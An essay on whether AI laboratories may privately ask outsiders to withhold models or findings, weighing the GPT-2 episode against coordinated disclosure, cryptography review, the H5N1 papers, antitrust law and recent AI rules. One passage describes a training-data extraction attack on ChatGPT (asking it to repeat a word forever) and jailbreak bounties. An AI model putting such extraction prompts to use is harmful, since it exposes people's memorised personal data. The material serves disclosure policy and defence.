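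A laboratory benefits when a free competing model or an embarrassing finding stays private, and it can also profit from warning that a model is dangerous. In 2019, OpenAI was moving away from being a nonprofit and raising capital, and Shevlane reports that onlookers presumed it was talking up GPT-2's dangers to attract investment.

### The case for asking

The opposite argument also has four premises:

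1. Anyone may give another person reasons for or against a decision.
2. The outsider remains free to refuse.
3. The laboratory may know of dangers that others don't.
4. Staying silent about a serious danger would be worse than raising it privately.

If these are true, a laboratory may ask an outsider to withhold a model or finding.

People often advise one another about publishing. A professor or a journalist may urge a student to publish her model, and it would be odd if only the people who had built similar models had to keep quiet. Their experience could also be valuable. A laboratory may have trained a similar model a year earlier and found in testing that its output included instructions for a particular attack. The student might not think to test for that.

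The premise about silence is easiest to accept when the danger is severe. Suppose a laboratory's employee knows that a competing startup's planned release would let anyone break into hospital computers. If she says nothing because she worries about a conflict of interest, and patients die, that worry will sound like a poor excuse.

This point also has an economic version. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) argue that AI companies have too little incentive to prevent harm to people who aren't their customers, because the companies seldom bear the cost. A startup deciding alone may therefore overlook the people critics want to protect. A competitor who reminds the startup of them could improve its decision, even if the competitor has mixed motives.

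### What the two sides really dispute

Critics of these private requests can accept that anyone may give reasons for withholding work, and defenders can accept that laboratories often gain when outsiders stay silent. They disagree more about whether outsiders are free to refuse, whether the laboratory's knowledge is reliable, whether its only alternative to asking privately is to say nothing, and what should follow from a conflict of interest.

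Some outsiders are freer than others to refuse a laboratory's request. Buchanan and Keohane say consent can confer legitimacy only if it is substantially voluntary, and they doubt that a weak state's decision to join the World Trade Organization meets that standard, since staying out would harm it so much. The same doubt applies to the consent of an outsider who depends on the laboratory for access or computing.

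A laboratory also has options between making a private request and saying nothing. It could publish a general warning, or tell a university biosecurity group about the danger and let that group contact the outsider. A warning from a group with no stake in the outcome would be easier to trust, but finding one takes time, and the laboratory would have to share the dangerous information with more people.

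It seems too strict to keep a laboratory out of the decision because of its conflict of interest, as critics would. Surgeons earn money from operations, but we let them recommend surgery and expect patients to get a second opinion. The conflict does mean that an outsider should infer less from the fact that a laboratory has asked.

Suppose 100 out of 1,000 models are dangerous, and a laboratory asks the makers of 90 of those to withhold them. If the laboratory has no commercial stake, it also mistakenly asks the makers of 45 harmless models, so someone who receives a request has a 67% chance of holding a dangerous model (90 out of 135). If it instead competes with all these people, and its interests lead it to see danger in 540 of the harmless models, the chance falls to 14% (90 out of 630), even if every employee sincerely believes what she says. Evidence that the outsider can check for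 herself doesn't lose its value in this way, so a laboratory with a conflict of interest should supply more of it.

The two conclusions conflict less than they seem to. The case for asking supports a right to inform people and make a request, but not a right to have them comply. The case against is strongest when a laboratory expects compliance, or makes so many requests that it is in effect setting a rule for the field. Such a laboratory needs something closer to a right to rule, so Buchanan and Keohane's criteria become relevant. These include whether a feasible alternative, such as a public agency, could do the job much better, and whether the laboratory follows the standards it professes. Buchanan and Keohane also presume that an institution is illegitimate if it persistently withholds the information outsiders need to judge it, and a secret programme of requests would fail on that ground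 alone.

### Who can judge the danger

The case for asking relies heavily on the laboratory knowing more than the outsider. In 2019 many AI researchers doubted that OpenAI knew more than they did about GPT-2's risks. They saw its safety as a research question that the research community should answer. A postdoctoral researcher told Shevlane that a model's uses and risks become clear only once many people can try different things with it. Some researchers resented that OpenAI had let journalists use GPT-2 before other scientists could.

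Robin, one of Shevlane's interviewees at OpenAI, thought these critics were claiming too much. AI researchers could help a lot with technical problems such as detecting machine-written text. But on how someone might use a model to topple governments in East Africa, Robin said, "no-one in the AI community has a clue how to think about that". OpenAI was talking to disinformation experts, who did know how to think about it.

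Both sides had a point, because they were talking about different parts of the risk. AI researchers are well placed to find out whether a model can write a convincing fake article, but less able to judge whether a propagandist would bother to use it or whether readers would care. How much risk is worth accepting for a more useful tool is partly a question of values, so neither kind of expert has special authority over it.

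Letting everyone investigate also poses a practical problem. A doctoral student at Berkeley agreed that open access clarifies what a model can do, but admitted that if it turns out to be dangerous, "at that point, it's too late". Shevlane put a similar objection to Zellers, who had defended Grover by pointing to its detectors. Shevlane asked whether handing out 1,000 machine guns and 1,000 bulletproof vests would make the world safer. Zellers agreed that it wouldn't, but said researchers should get access to the guns so that they could design better defences. This is a good argument for sharing a model with researchers, but not for giving it to everybody.

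OpenAI's own expertise was limited. Cameron told Shevlane that in April 2019 a colleague on the policy team "successfully freaked me out" by pointing out how little research they had to support good decisions about the larger models. OpenAI's four outside partners were a small fraction of the people who could have helped. Zellers's group had also sought access, and built its own model partly because OpenAI offered only a demonstration version of GPT-2, which was too restricted for the research the group had planned.

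OpenAI also failed to foresee how people would use a later model. In 2021 it began a staged release of CLIP, which it had trained to match images with captions. Its staff had worried about surveillance, but users instead paired CLIP with image generators to make pictures from typed descriptions. Robin said the company had not given this use much attention. OpenAI had been right to feel uncertain, but its knowledge of how to build a model did not enable it to predict how people would use it.

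Scientists may also define a risk so that their own expertise is central. Shevlane cites the historian Benjamin Hurlbut's work on the 1975 Asilomar conference, where biologists discussed the safety of combining DNA from different organisms. Hurlbut argues that the biologists confined the problem to the laboratory, which excluded ecologists and the public. AI companies could do the same by treating a dispute about who should have a technology as a question about test scores.

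A laboratory's right to make a private request depends partly on whether it knows about the outsider's particular model. OpenAI knew a lot about GPT-2 when it called Leahy, but his copy turned out to be far worse than anyone had assumed. A laboratory with only general worries would do better to offer help with testing than to ask the outsider to withhold the model.

### When the outsider is a competitor

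A request to a rival company also raises a legal problem. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, forbids agreements that restrain trade, which courts read as covering only unreasonable restraints. A startup that promises a laboratory it will keep its product off the market may have made an agreement under the section, whereas one that reads the laboratory's warning and independently decides to wait has not. Courts can infer an agreement from what companies say and do, even without a signed contract. Even an unsuccessful request carries some risk, since the Federal Trade Commission has used a separate law against companies that invited competitors to collude.

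A laboratory's natural defence of such an agreement is that the product was dangerous. Engineers tried a similar defence in the US Supreme Court case *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). Their society's code of ethics banned members from submitting competitive bids, so clients had to choose an engineer before discussing the price. The society said price competition would lead to inferior engineering and endanger the public. The trial court rejected this justification and issued an injunction against the ban.

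The Supreme Court upheld that ruling. It said judges should ask whether a restraint helps or harms competition, not whether competition is good for a particular industry, even when shoddy engineering could be dangerous. MTSU's *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, an encyclopedia entry, adds that the engineers' rights of free speech and association did not protect them. The principle that anyone may give reasons therefore has a legal limit, since a laboratory may tell a rival what it thinks but can't make an agreement lawful by calling it a conversation.

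The decision in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* may leave some room for safety rules. In a separate opinion, Blackmun declined to suggest that the law forbids every professional rule that reduces competition overall. But his reason was that some professions have a long history of regulating themselves, and AI companies have no such history. The society was still explaining the case to its members decades later, in *Engineering Ethics and Antitrust Law* (2025).

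Askell and colleagues, who all worked at OpenAI when they wrote their paper, explain why companies might want to cooperate anyway. If each company fears that its rivals will rush, all of them may cut back on safety, even though they would all prefer to be careful. Suppose a company gets *a* if both companies are careful, *b* if it alone is careful, *c* if it alone rushes and *d* if both rush. If it thinks the other will be careful with probability *p*, being careful is worthwhile when:

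*p* × *a* + (1 − *p*) × *b* > *p* × *c* + (1 − *p*) × *d*

If *a* = 3, *b* = 0, *c* = 2 and *d* = 1, care is worthwhile when *p* is above one half, so a phone call that raises *p* from 0.4 to 0.6 changes the decision. If rushing alone is worth 5 instead of 2, trust isn't enough, because rushing is better whatever the other company does.

But the same numbers could describe two shops deciding whether to keep their prices high. For them, being "careful" means not undercutting each other, and calling to reassure each other of this would be the start of a cartel. Askell and colleagues note that a price war is bad for companies but mostly good for customers, whereas a race to cut safety harms the public, as pollution does. The formula can't distinguish the two cases because it leaves out everyone except the companies.

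They want companies to keep competing on research but stop competing to spend less on safety. That works well when companies share tests or jointly defend against a new attack. But they also consider willingness to delay a release part of responsible development, and an agreement between rivals to delay is much harder to distinguish from an agreement not to compete.

Askell and colleagues discuss antitrust law briefly. They say joint research must promote competition and comply with the law, and cite guidelines that the Federal Trade Commission and the Justice Department issued in 2000. The agencies withdrew those guidelines in December 2024. Askell and colleagues also compare two industries that regulate themselves. The American nuclear industry's inspection body has a better reputation than the chemical industry's safety programme, possibly because a government regulator can monitor it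 and impose penalties. A regulator would also make it harder for AI companies to pass off a commercial bargain as a safety measure.

### A hobbyist and a startup

Imagine that a hobbyist has trained a model on data about viruses and plans to publish the weights. An employee of an AI laboratory has tested a similar model and found that it could help someone make a virus more contagious. Her company sells nothing comparable. She phones the hobbyist, explains the danger in general terms and asks him to wait.

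Nearly everything favours the employee's call. Publishing would expose many people, who have no say in it, to a danger that nobody could undo. The company gains little from his silence. A public appeal could lead criminals to his computer. Competition law is unlikely to matter, because he isn't selling anything and has no business that competes with her company. If the employee is confident in her tests, she arguably has a duty to phone him.

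She has the right to call the hobbyist, but that doesn't give her the right to decide what happens to his model. She may know a lot about neural networks but little about viruses, and the model could be useless, or it could be valuable for designing vaccines. It would be sensible for her to ask him to wait a few weeks while biosecurity specialists examine it. If he refuses, she can take her evidence to the public authorities, who have powers her company shouldn't try to imitate.

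Suppose a startup is about to launch a chatbot that works as well as a laboratory's own and costs $8 a month instead of $20. The laboratory's head of policy phones the founder, says that scammers could misuse the chatbot, and asks for a six-month delay. If 100,000 of the laboratory's customers would have switched, the delay preserves $12 million of its revenue and costs those customers, who are also members of the public and were not consulted, $7.2 million in savings.

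The laboratory's reason is also weak, because scammers can already use its own chatbot. It is asking the startup to meet a standard it doesn't meet itself. If the founder agrees, the two companies may have made an illegal agreement, and the engineers' case suggests that citing public safety would not be a defense. The laboratory shouldn't make this request, even politely.

The second case is harder if the startup's chatbot also gives working instructions for making a nerve agent, which the laboratory's chatbot refuses to do. The head of policy then has a good reason to phone, but her company still stands to gain $12 million from a delay. She should tell the founder how to reproduce the problem and not mention the launch date. The founder can then check the claim, fix the flaw and launch the next day if the fix works.

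## Published rules and disclosure procedures compared

A founder who hears that their new chatbot gives working instructions for a nerve agent needs to know how to reproduce the problem, how long they have to fix it, and when other people will find out. Computer-security researchers often face these questions and have a published procedure for answering them, called coordinated disclosure. Someone who finds a flaw reports it privately, then publishes the details once it is fixed or a set deadline passes.

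### How coordinated disclosure works

The procedure usually has five steps:

1. The finder privately sends the vendor (the company or project that makes the software) enough detail to reproduce the flaw.
2. The vendor acknowledges the report, ideally within a few days, and checks it.
3. The vendor writes a fix and sends it to users.
4. A deadline, commonly 90 days, runs from the day of the report, whether or not the vendor replies.
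5. The finder publishes.

Project Zero, a Google team that hunts for flaws in widely used software, is the best-known user of the 90-day deadline. According to Google Project Zero (2019), each of its reports includes the sentence "This bug is subject to a 90 day disclosure deadline." If the vendor releases a fix in time, the team publishes the report 30 days after the fix, so that users have time to install it. If there is no fix, the team publishes on day 90.

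In July 2025 Google's Project Zero began publicly announcing its flaw reports within about a week of making them. Willis (2025) explained that after one company sends a patch to another, such as a chip maker to a phone maker, phone users remain exposed until they install an update. Project Zero wants the announcements to speed up everyone in between. Its public log, *Reporting Transparency*, lists the vendor, product, report date and deadline. For example, one entry lists a flaw in Apple's macOS Frameworks, reported on 30 October 2026 with a deadline of 28 January 2027. The public can see that Apple has a flaw to fix, but attackers learn very little about it.

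### What the deadline changes

A disclosure deadline makes publication the default, so a vendor that wants more time has to ask for it and explain why. Without a deadline, the vendor can keep a flaw secret just by not replying.

In a hypothetical case, a fix would cost a vendor $200,000 and an attack would cost it $2 million. If the flaw stays secret, the vendor puts the chance of an attack at 5%, so its expected loss is $100,000 and doing nothing is cheaper. If publication would raise the chance to 50%, the expected loss is $1 million and the vendor will want to fix the flaw before then.

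In 2020, according to Security Magazine, Project Zero said that vendors had become much quicker and now fixed 97.7% of the flaws it reported within its deadline. The team was evaluating its own policy, and vendors may have sped up for other reasons too. But so many would probably not have met the deadline if missing it had no consequences.

The deadline gives the finder power that it could abuse. Schneier (2025), in *Google Project Zero Changes Its Disclosure Policy*, liked the extra pressure on vendors but pointed out that Google isn't neutral, because it benefits when people lose confidence in its competitors' products. Project Zero limits this problem by stating its terms in advance and applying them to Google's own products. It also makes exceptions, as it did for the Spectre and Meltdown flaws, which it reported to chip makers in June 2017. The details came out only in January 2018 because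 so many companies had to prepare fixes.

### Reporting flaws in AI systems

Researchers have already used this procedure for AI. In 2023 Milad Nasr, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues found that asking ChatGPT to repeat one word forever could make it print text it had memorised from its training data, including people's contact details. They told OpenAI on 30 August and published on 28 November, 90 days later.

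*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) argues that reporting of flaws in general-purpose AI lags far behind software security. It proposes a standard form for reporting flaws and rules of engagement setting out what testers may do. It also calls for companies to run disclosure programmes that cover many kinds of flaws and give testers legal protection. Finally, it recommends better ways of passing a report to everyone it affects, because a prompt that defeats one company's safeguards often works on another's. A tester who reports such a prompt only to OpenAI, and then agrees to stay quiet, may leave Google and Anthropic exposed to it.

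Testers need protection because trying to make a chatbot misbehave can break its terms of service. The company could close the tester's account or, in the United States, perhaps sue under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, an anti-hacking law. In 2022 the Justice Department told prosecutors not to charge good-faith security researchers under that law, but companies can still sue. It is also unclear whether someone testing a chatbot for racial bias counts as a security researcher. A "safe harbour" is a company's promise not to take action against testers who act in good faith and follow its rules, for example by leaving other users' data alone.

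A safe harbour makes a private request easier to refuse, because a researcher who knows her account is safe can concentrate on the company's reasons. But if the safe harbour's rules forbid her to publish without permission, she could lose its protection by refusing.

OpenAI's disclosure policy offers protection for good-faith research and asks researchers to keep details confidential until its security team authorises their release, which the team aims to do within 90 days. A researcher who never hears back from OpenAI is therefore supposed to stay quiet, whereas Project Zero's deadline makes a flaw public even if the vendor ignores the report. Uzonyi described being in roughly this position after reporting a flaw in ChatGPT to OpenAI.

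OpenAI can have good reasons for a stricter rule. In 2025 it offered $25,000 for a "universal jailbreak", a single prompt that would get past its safeguards on ten questions about biology, and participants had to sign a nondisclosure agreement covering their findings. Publishing a working prompt would let anyone use it, but the case for hiding that somebody found one is much weaker.

Coordinated disclosure suits findings about a laboratory's own products, because the laboratory can fix the products while the finder waits. It is less suitable when a laboratory asks an outsider to withhold a model the outsider built, because there may be nothing to fix, and the model can be just as dangerous when the deadline passes. A delay helps only if someone uses it to test the model, build defences or find a safer way to share it.

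### From a warning letter to voluntary review

Between 1977 and 1981, private warnings to cryptographers gave way to a written procedure. University researchers had begun publishing strong encryption methods, a field that had largely belonged to the National Security Agency (NSA), the US agency that intercepts and deciphers foreign communications. In July 1977 Joseph Meyer wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), which had published some of the work and was about to hold a symposium. According to the Senate Intelligence Committee, he suggested that members' discussions and publications might violate export regulations. The National Academies' *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) explains that these rules also restricted technical data, so presenting a paper could count as an export if foreigners could hear it.

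Meyer gave only his home address, but he worked for the NSA. *Scientific Communication and National Security* (National Academies, 1982) recounts that the IEEE went ahead anyway. Faculty advisers presented some graduate students' papers to ensure legal backing from their universities. The government took no action. The NSA's director, Bobby Inman, denied that the agency had tried to suppress the research and cited a Senate committee's finding that Meyer had written on his own initiative.

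It is hard to say whether Meyer's letter was a private citizen's warning about a legal risk or an attempt at pressure, but people who learned who employed him had reason to read it as a threat. The letter had little effect beyond causing some anxiety and leading the inventors of the RSA cipher, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to stop mailing out their paper for a few months while they took legal advice.

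The NSA had more success with a quieter request. IBM told the Senate Intelligence Committee that the agency's tests of IBM's new cipher, later the US Data Encryption Standard, had revealed sensitive information, and that the agency had asked the company not to discuss it publicly. The secret was probably differential cryptanalysis, a powerful way of attacking ciphers. Don Coppersmith, one of the cipher's designers, revealed in 1994 that IBM had known about the method since 1974 and had kept quiet after talking to the NSA. Academics did not publish the method until 1990.

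That is far longer than OpenAI achieved with GPT-2, partly because hardly anyone else knew the secret. But silence also meant that IBM couldn't explain how it had strengthened its cipher against the attack, so outsiders spent years suspecting that the NSA had planted a weakness in it.

Inman still wanted academics to hold back, and began to say so openly. The Encryption Compendium reports that the NSA sought a law limiting publication but could not get one, and turned to voluntary review. At the agency's request, the American Council on Education set up a study group, which proposed a procedure in February 1981. The NSA would invite authors to send it their manuscripts, review them promptly, and explain any changes or delay it wanted, as far as secrecy allowed. An author who disagreed could go to a five-member advisory committee, with a majority chosen from names supplied by the National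 Academy of Sciences. Authors did not have to submit anything or follow the NSA's advice.

One member, the computer scientist George Davida, dissented and argued that restraints on this research were unnecessary. He had reason to be wary, since the government had put a secrecy order on one of his inventions in 1978 and then lifted it after protests. Inman, by then deputy director of the CIA, made the voluntary scheme sound less voluntary in January 1982, when he told scientists that a "tidal wave" of public outrage could bring laws against publication if they didn't cooperate. Because he had influence over what Congress heard, his warning could sound like a threat.

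The procedure gave the NSA an early look at some papers and gave authors reasons for any objection and a way to appeal. Like a private request, it could not keep a paper secret if one person chose to release it. In 1989 the NSA asked Xerox not to publish a paper by Ralph Merkle on new ciphers, and Xerox was willing to comply. But a reviewer passed a copy to the activist John Gilmore, who posted it online.

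### The bird flu papers

In 2011 a federal panel openly advised two research groups to withhold details of their work on H5N1 bird flu, and a few months later it reversed that advice. The virus often kills the people it infects but rarely spreads between them. The groups, led by Yoshihiro Kawaoka at the University of Wisconsin and Ron Fouchier at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam, had altered it so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which scientists often use to study human flu.

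The panel, the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), recommended in December removing details from both papers because it feared bioterrorism or an accidental release, as CIDRAP News' *NSABB reverses recommendation on H5N1 studies* (2012) reports. The board could not enforce the recommendation. The journals *Nature* and *Science* agreed to it in principle, but only if the US government found a way to get the missing details to people who needed them, according to Scientific American's *Research on Highly Contagious Avian Flu Now Likely to Be Published*.

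Experts then argued about the advice in public. In February 2012 a meeting at the World Health Organization favoured full publication. Both teams revised their papers, and the board met again at the end of March. It voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's paper in full, and 12 to 6 to publish Fouchier's data, methods and conclusions after further revision (NSABB, 2012). The NIH, which had funded both studies, said that the board had considered clearer manuscripts, advice from flu specialists, unpublished data on the disease and security information. Kawaoka told Scientific American (*Biosecurity Board Recommends Publication of Mutant-Flu Studies*) that he thought the board now understood the public-health implications better. His group had explained that viruses already in circulation needed very few mutations to spread this way, which made the results useful for spotting dangerous strains.

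*The Scientist* reported that the government accepted the new advice on 20 April. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May and *Science* published Fouchier's in June, roughly four and a half months and six months after the December advice. No details stayed secret in the end. If the second decision was right, the delay gave experts time to correct the board's advice, though six members voted against part of that decision.

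The board became involved very late. According to Scientific American's *Biosecurity Panel Flailed in Oversight of Mutant Bird Flu*, an earlier expert panel had paid close attention to biosafety, but the virologist Robert Webster, one of its members, said that worries about misuse "didn't really surface". Paul Keim, who chaired the NSABB, thought they should have. By December the researchers had finished the work, and Fouchier had described his results at a conference. An AI laboratory that contacts a startup a week before launch is similarly late. It would do better to publish its concerns about a type of model before anyone spends money training one.

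The board's openness also made its recommendation easier to correct if it was mistaken. If an official had instead persuaded Kawaoka privately in December, the World Health Organization would have had no recommendation to dispute.

### What current rules contain about requests

None of the main rules on frontier AI deals with a laboratory asking an outsider to withhold a model. Only the EU's code limits delays to an outsider's findings, and only for certain testers.

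California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report on new models. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the full text. The law applies to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations and places heavier duties on companies with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must disclose how far outside evaluators were involved in assessing a new model, but not what those evaluators had to agree to. A company that redacts a document the law requires must describe and justify the redaction as far as it safely can and keep the unredacted version for five years, but it has no such duties when it persuades someone else to leave something out.

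SB 53 also forbids developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their own models. A laboratory that exaggerated the danger of a student's model would not break this rule. The law also bans contracts that stop certain employees from telling the authorities about serious dangers. This protection covers only employees responsible for dealing with the risk of critical incidents, not outside testers or hobbyists. Members of the public can report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services, but the law's definition of an incident doesn't include a request to stay silent.

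New York's RAISE Act is similar. The governor signed the final amendments in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), and the act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Developers will have 72 hours to report a critical incident, compared with 15 days in California, and fines can reach $3 million for each repeat violation. The bill published by the New York State Senate exempts academic research at accredited colleges in the state and gives private persons no right to sue under it. Large developers must name contacts to answer the state's questions, but they do not have to answer questions from outsiders. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) reports that the final version dropped earlier provisions on outside audits and whistleblowers. The act's sections on transparency, reporting and penalties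 do not mention requests to withhold work.

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, goes further. Companies can use it voluntarily to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Those that sign its safety chapter promise to give some independent evaluators free access to their most powerful models. They also promise not to retaliate, legally or technically, against these evaluators for testing a model or publishing their findings, provided the evaluators meet certain conditions, including following the company's public disclosure procedure. That procedure may not delay or block publication for more than 30 business days after the company learns of the findings, unless a longer delay is exceptionally necessary, for instance because publication would materially increase a serious risk.

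This rule is the closest thing to a published limit on requests for silence. It sets a deadline and protects an evaluator who refuses to wait past it. But the company largely decides which evaluators it admits, and the exception could grow if companies invoke it often. The code does not address requests that a student or a rival withhold their own model.

The White House obtained a different set of promises on 29 September 2026. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers: controls on a company's models, an internal team to check those controls, an outside assessment, and oversight by an independent board committee. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes the promise to "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator". The president called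 the accord morally binding, but Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, found no announced means of enforcing it.

The six companies have since agreed to hire their auditors by 31 December. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. The four layers concern what happens inside the companies. They have no rule on requests to other outsiders or on how much the auditors may publish, which companies and evaluators were still negotiating that autumn. The federal framework for testing new models could not be checked for such rules either, because the White House had not published it when ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked for it in September.

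If a laboratory employee phones a student and asks her not to publish, none of these rules requires the employee to write anything down. General law on threats, contracts and competition still applies, but the new rules add almost nothing to it.

### How the methods compare

The table sets a private request beside Project Zero's version of coordinated disclosure and the open advice of a board like the NSABB.

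| | Private request | Coordinated disclosure | Public advisory board |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | A call within a day | Private contact at once, publication usually within 120 days | Months |
| Coverage | Anyone the laboratory can find | Fixable flaws in someone's product | Work that reaches the board |
| Reasons given | Whatever the caller chooses | Technical evidence the vendor can check | Published, except for sensitive details |
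| Time limit | None unless the parties agree one | 90 days, or 30 days after a timely fix | None fixed in the H5N1 case |
| Appeal | The outsider can refuse | The vendor can ask for more time | Authors can revise and argue again |
| Public record | Usually none | Notice within about a week, details later | Recommendations and votes |

Speed is the best argument for private requests. If a hobbyist plans to publish a dangerous virus model tonight, a board that meets next month would meet too late to help. This is a reason to let laboratories phone first, but it doesn't explain why there should be no written record a week later.

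Private requests and published procedures reach different people. A laboratory can phone anybody it knows about, including people who have never heard of a disclosure procedure. But OpenAI did not know about some of the groups copying GPT-2, and two students who wrote to its staff got no reply. A published procedure with an address and a promise to answer would have given those students somewhere to write, but it wouldn't have reached people who wanted to prove OpenAI wrong and had no interest in its advice.

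A student who is privately asked to withhold a model or findings can refuse, but she may have nobody to ask whether the danger is real. In coordinated disclosure, the vendor can reproduce the flaw itself, so there is less need to appeal to a third party. Claims about how criminals might use a new model are much harder to check, so a second opinion on them is probably more useful than a disclosure deadline.

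### The 2019 case under a coordinated procedure

If such a procedure had existed when Connor Leahy decided to publish his copy of GPT-2, he would have written to OpenAI and an independent adviser on 6 June 2019, the day he actually announced his plan. The rest of this example assumes a 90-day limit and Project Zero's practice of giving early public notice.

| Date in 2019 | What would have happened |
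|---|---|
| 6 June | Leahy sends sample text, test scores and his planned release date of 1 July |
| By 13 June | OpenAI either asks in writing for a delay or confirms that it isn't asking for one; a log shows only that somebody has a large text model under discussion |
| By 30 June | The adviser checks the model and gives a non-binding opinion |
| 4 September | Any request expires, and Leahy decides for himself |

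A written request would have required OpenAI to say what it wanted and given Leahy something to show other people. On the call, its staff told him about misuse without explicitly asking him to withhold anything, which was tactful but left him to infer their wishes.

The test would have mattered most, because Leahy's copy was far worse than he believed. He found this out within a week, once he compared it properly with the original. An adviser who saw the scores from that comparison would probably have told OpenAI that its worries about misuse did not apply to this model. The request would then have lapsed in June, well before the deadline.

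If Leahy's copy had been good, waiting the full 90 days would have delayed its release by 65 days beyond 1 July. But the two Brown students published their copy on 22 August, 52 days into that delay, so Leahy would have withheld his for almost two weeks after people could download an equivalent model. A sensible request would therefore end at the deadline or when an equivalent model becomes public, whichever comes first.

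The procedure handles Buck Shlegeris's argument badly. He persuaded Leahy to withhold the model for the sake of future norms, whether or not this particular model was harmful. No test could check that argument, and it would have been as strong on 4 September as in June. Leahy could still have withheld his model permanently because he agreed with Shlegeris, but that would have been his own choice after the request had expired.

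Under a private procedure, Shlegeris might never have heard about the case, since he reportedly would not have called Leahy without the public post. The procedure could therefore have lost the one argument that changed Leahy's mind. The adviser could reduce this risk by publishing the general question, such as whether people should release copies of a model whose makers are withholding it, and inviting answers. Leahy did this rather well on his own. A formal procedure would help a less confident student more than it would have helped Leahy, who was willing to argue in public and would have gained little beyond a proper test and a clear end date.

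### Modest reforms and their costs

A laboratory could adopt the useful parts of these procedures without waiting for a new law. The companies that signed the September accord have also agreed to meet regularly about safety standards, and they could use those meetings to write common terms for requests.

The simplest change would be for laboratories to put their reasons in writing. Within a few days of any call, the laboratory would send a short note stating what it wants withheld, why, what evidence the outsider can check, and whether it would profit from the outsider's silence. A student could show the note to her supervisor or a lawyer, and a laboratory employee would be less likely to make a threat in writing than on a call.

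The main drawback is that the note makes companies more cautious. Their lawyers will worry that a court could read it, especially if it goes to a competitor, and may forbid some useful requests or make the reasons too vague to help anyone. The note can also leak, so it should leave out the technical details of the danger. These drawbacks seem acceptable given what outsiders gain.

Each request could also expire, perhaps after 90 days, unless the laboratory gave new reasons for extending it. This copies the most effective part of coordinated disclosure, the deadline, which would push the laboratory to act before the request lapsed. But some dangers, such as a model that helps people make a virus more contagious, may be as great after 90 days as before. The laboratory should then have to convince someone else that the silence should continue, or take the matter to the public authorities. If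 it could renew its own request, it could extend the silence indefinitely.

That someone else could be an independent adviser. An outsider who doubted the laboratory's reasons could also consult the adviser. The cryptographers' advisory committee had a similar job in 1981. The adviser's opinion would not bind either side, and the outsider could publish without waiting for it.

Good advisers would be hard to find. Few people understand both large models and a field such as virology, and many of them work for laboratories or hope to. Ten days of advice at $1,500 a day would cost $15,000, which OpenAI could easily afford but most students could not. An adviser paid by the laboratory would have a reason to please it, so it would be better for several companies to pay into a fund that someone else runs. Any adviser could also leak the secret. Using advisers would be worth the trouble mainly for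 long delays and abandoned releases, not for a request to wait a week.

Finally, a public log could list each request after a delay of perhaps a year, with the type of work, the general reason, the length of the silence and the outcome. Project Zero's log shows that such entries need not reveal much. Similarly, California's Office of Emergency Services must publish anonymised totals for safety incidents every year from 2027. In a small field, though, readers may guess who an entry is about, and some entries would need a much longer delay.

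A laboratory could also easily leave requests out of a log that only it fills in, so outsiders should be able to file their own entries with whoever keeps the log. Suppose a laboratory hides ten requests, each made to a different recipient, and each recipient independently has a 30% chance of reporting theirs. The chance that at least one is reported is 1 − 0.7^10, or about 97%. Recipients who depend on the laboratory would be less likely to report, so the real chance could be much lower, and whoever keeps the log would have to protect their names.
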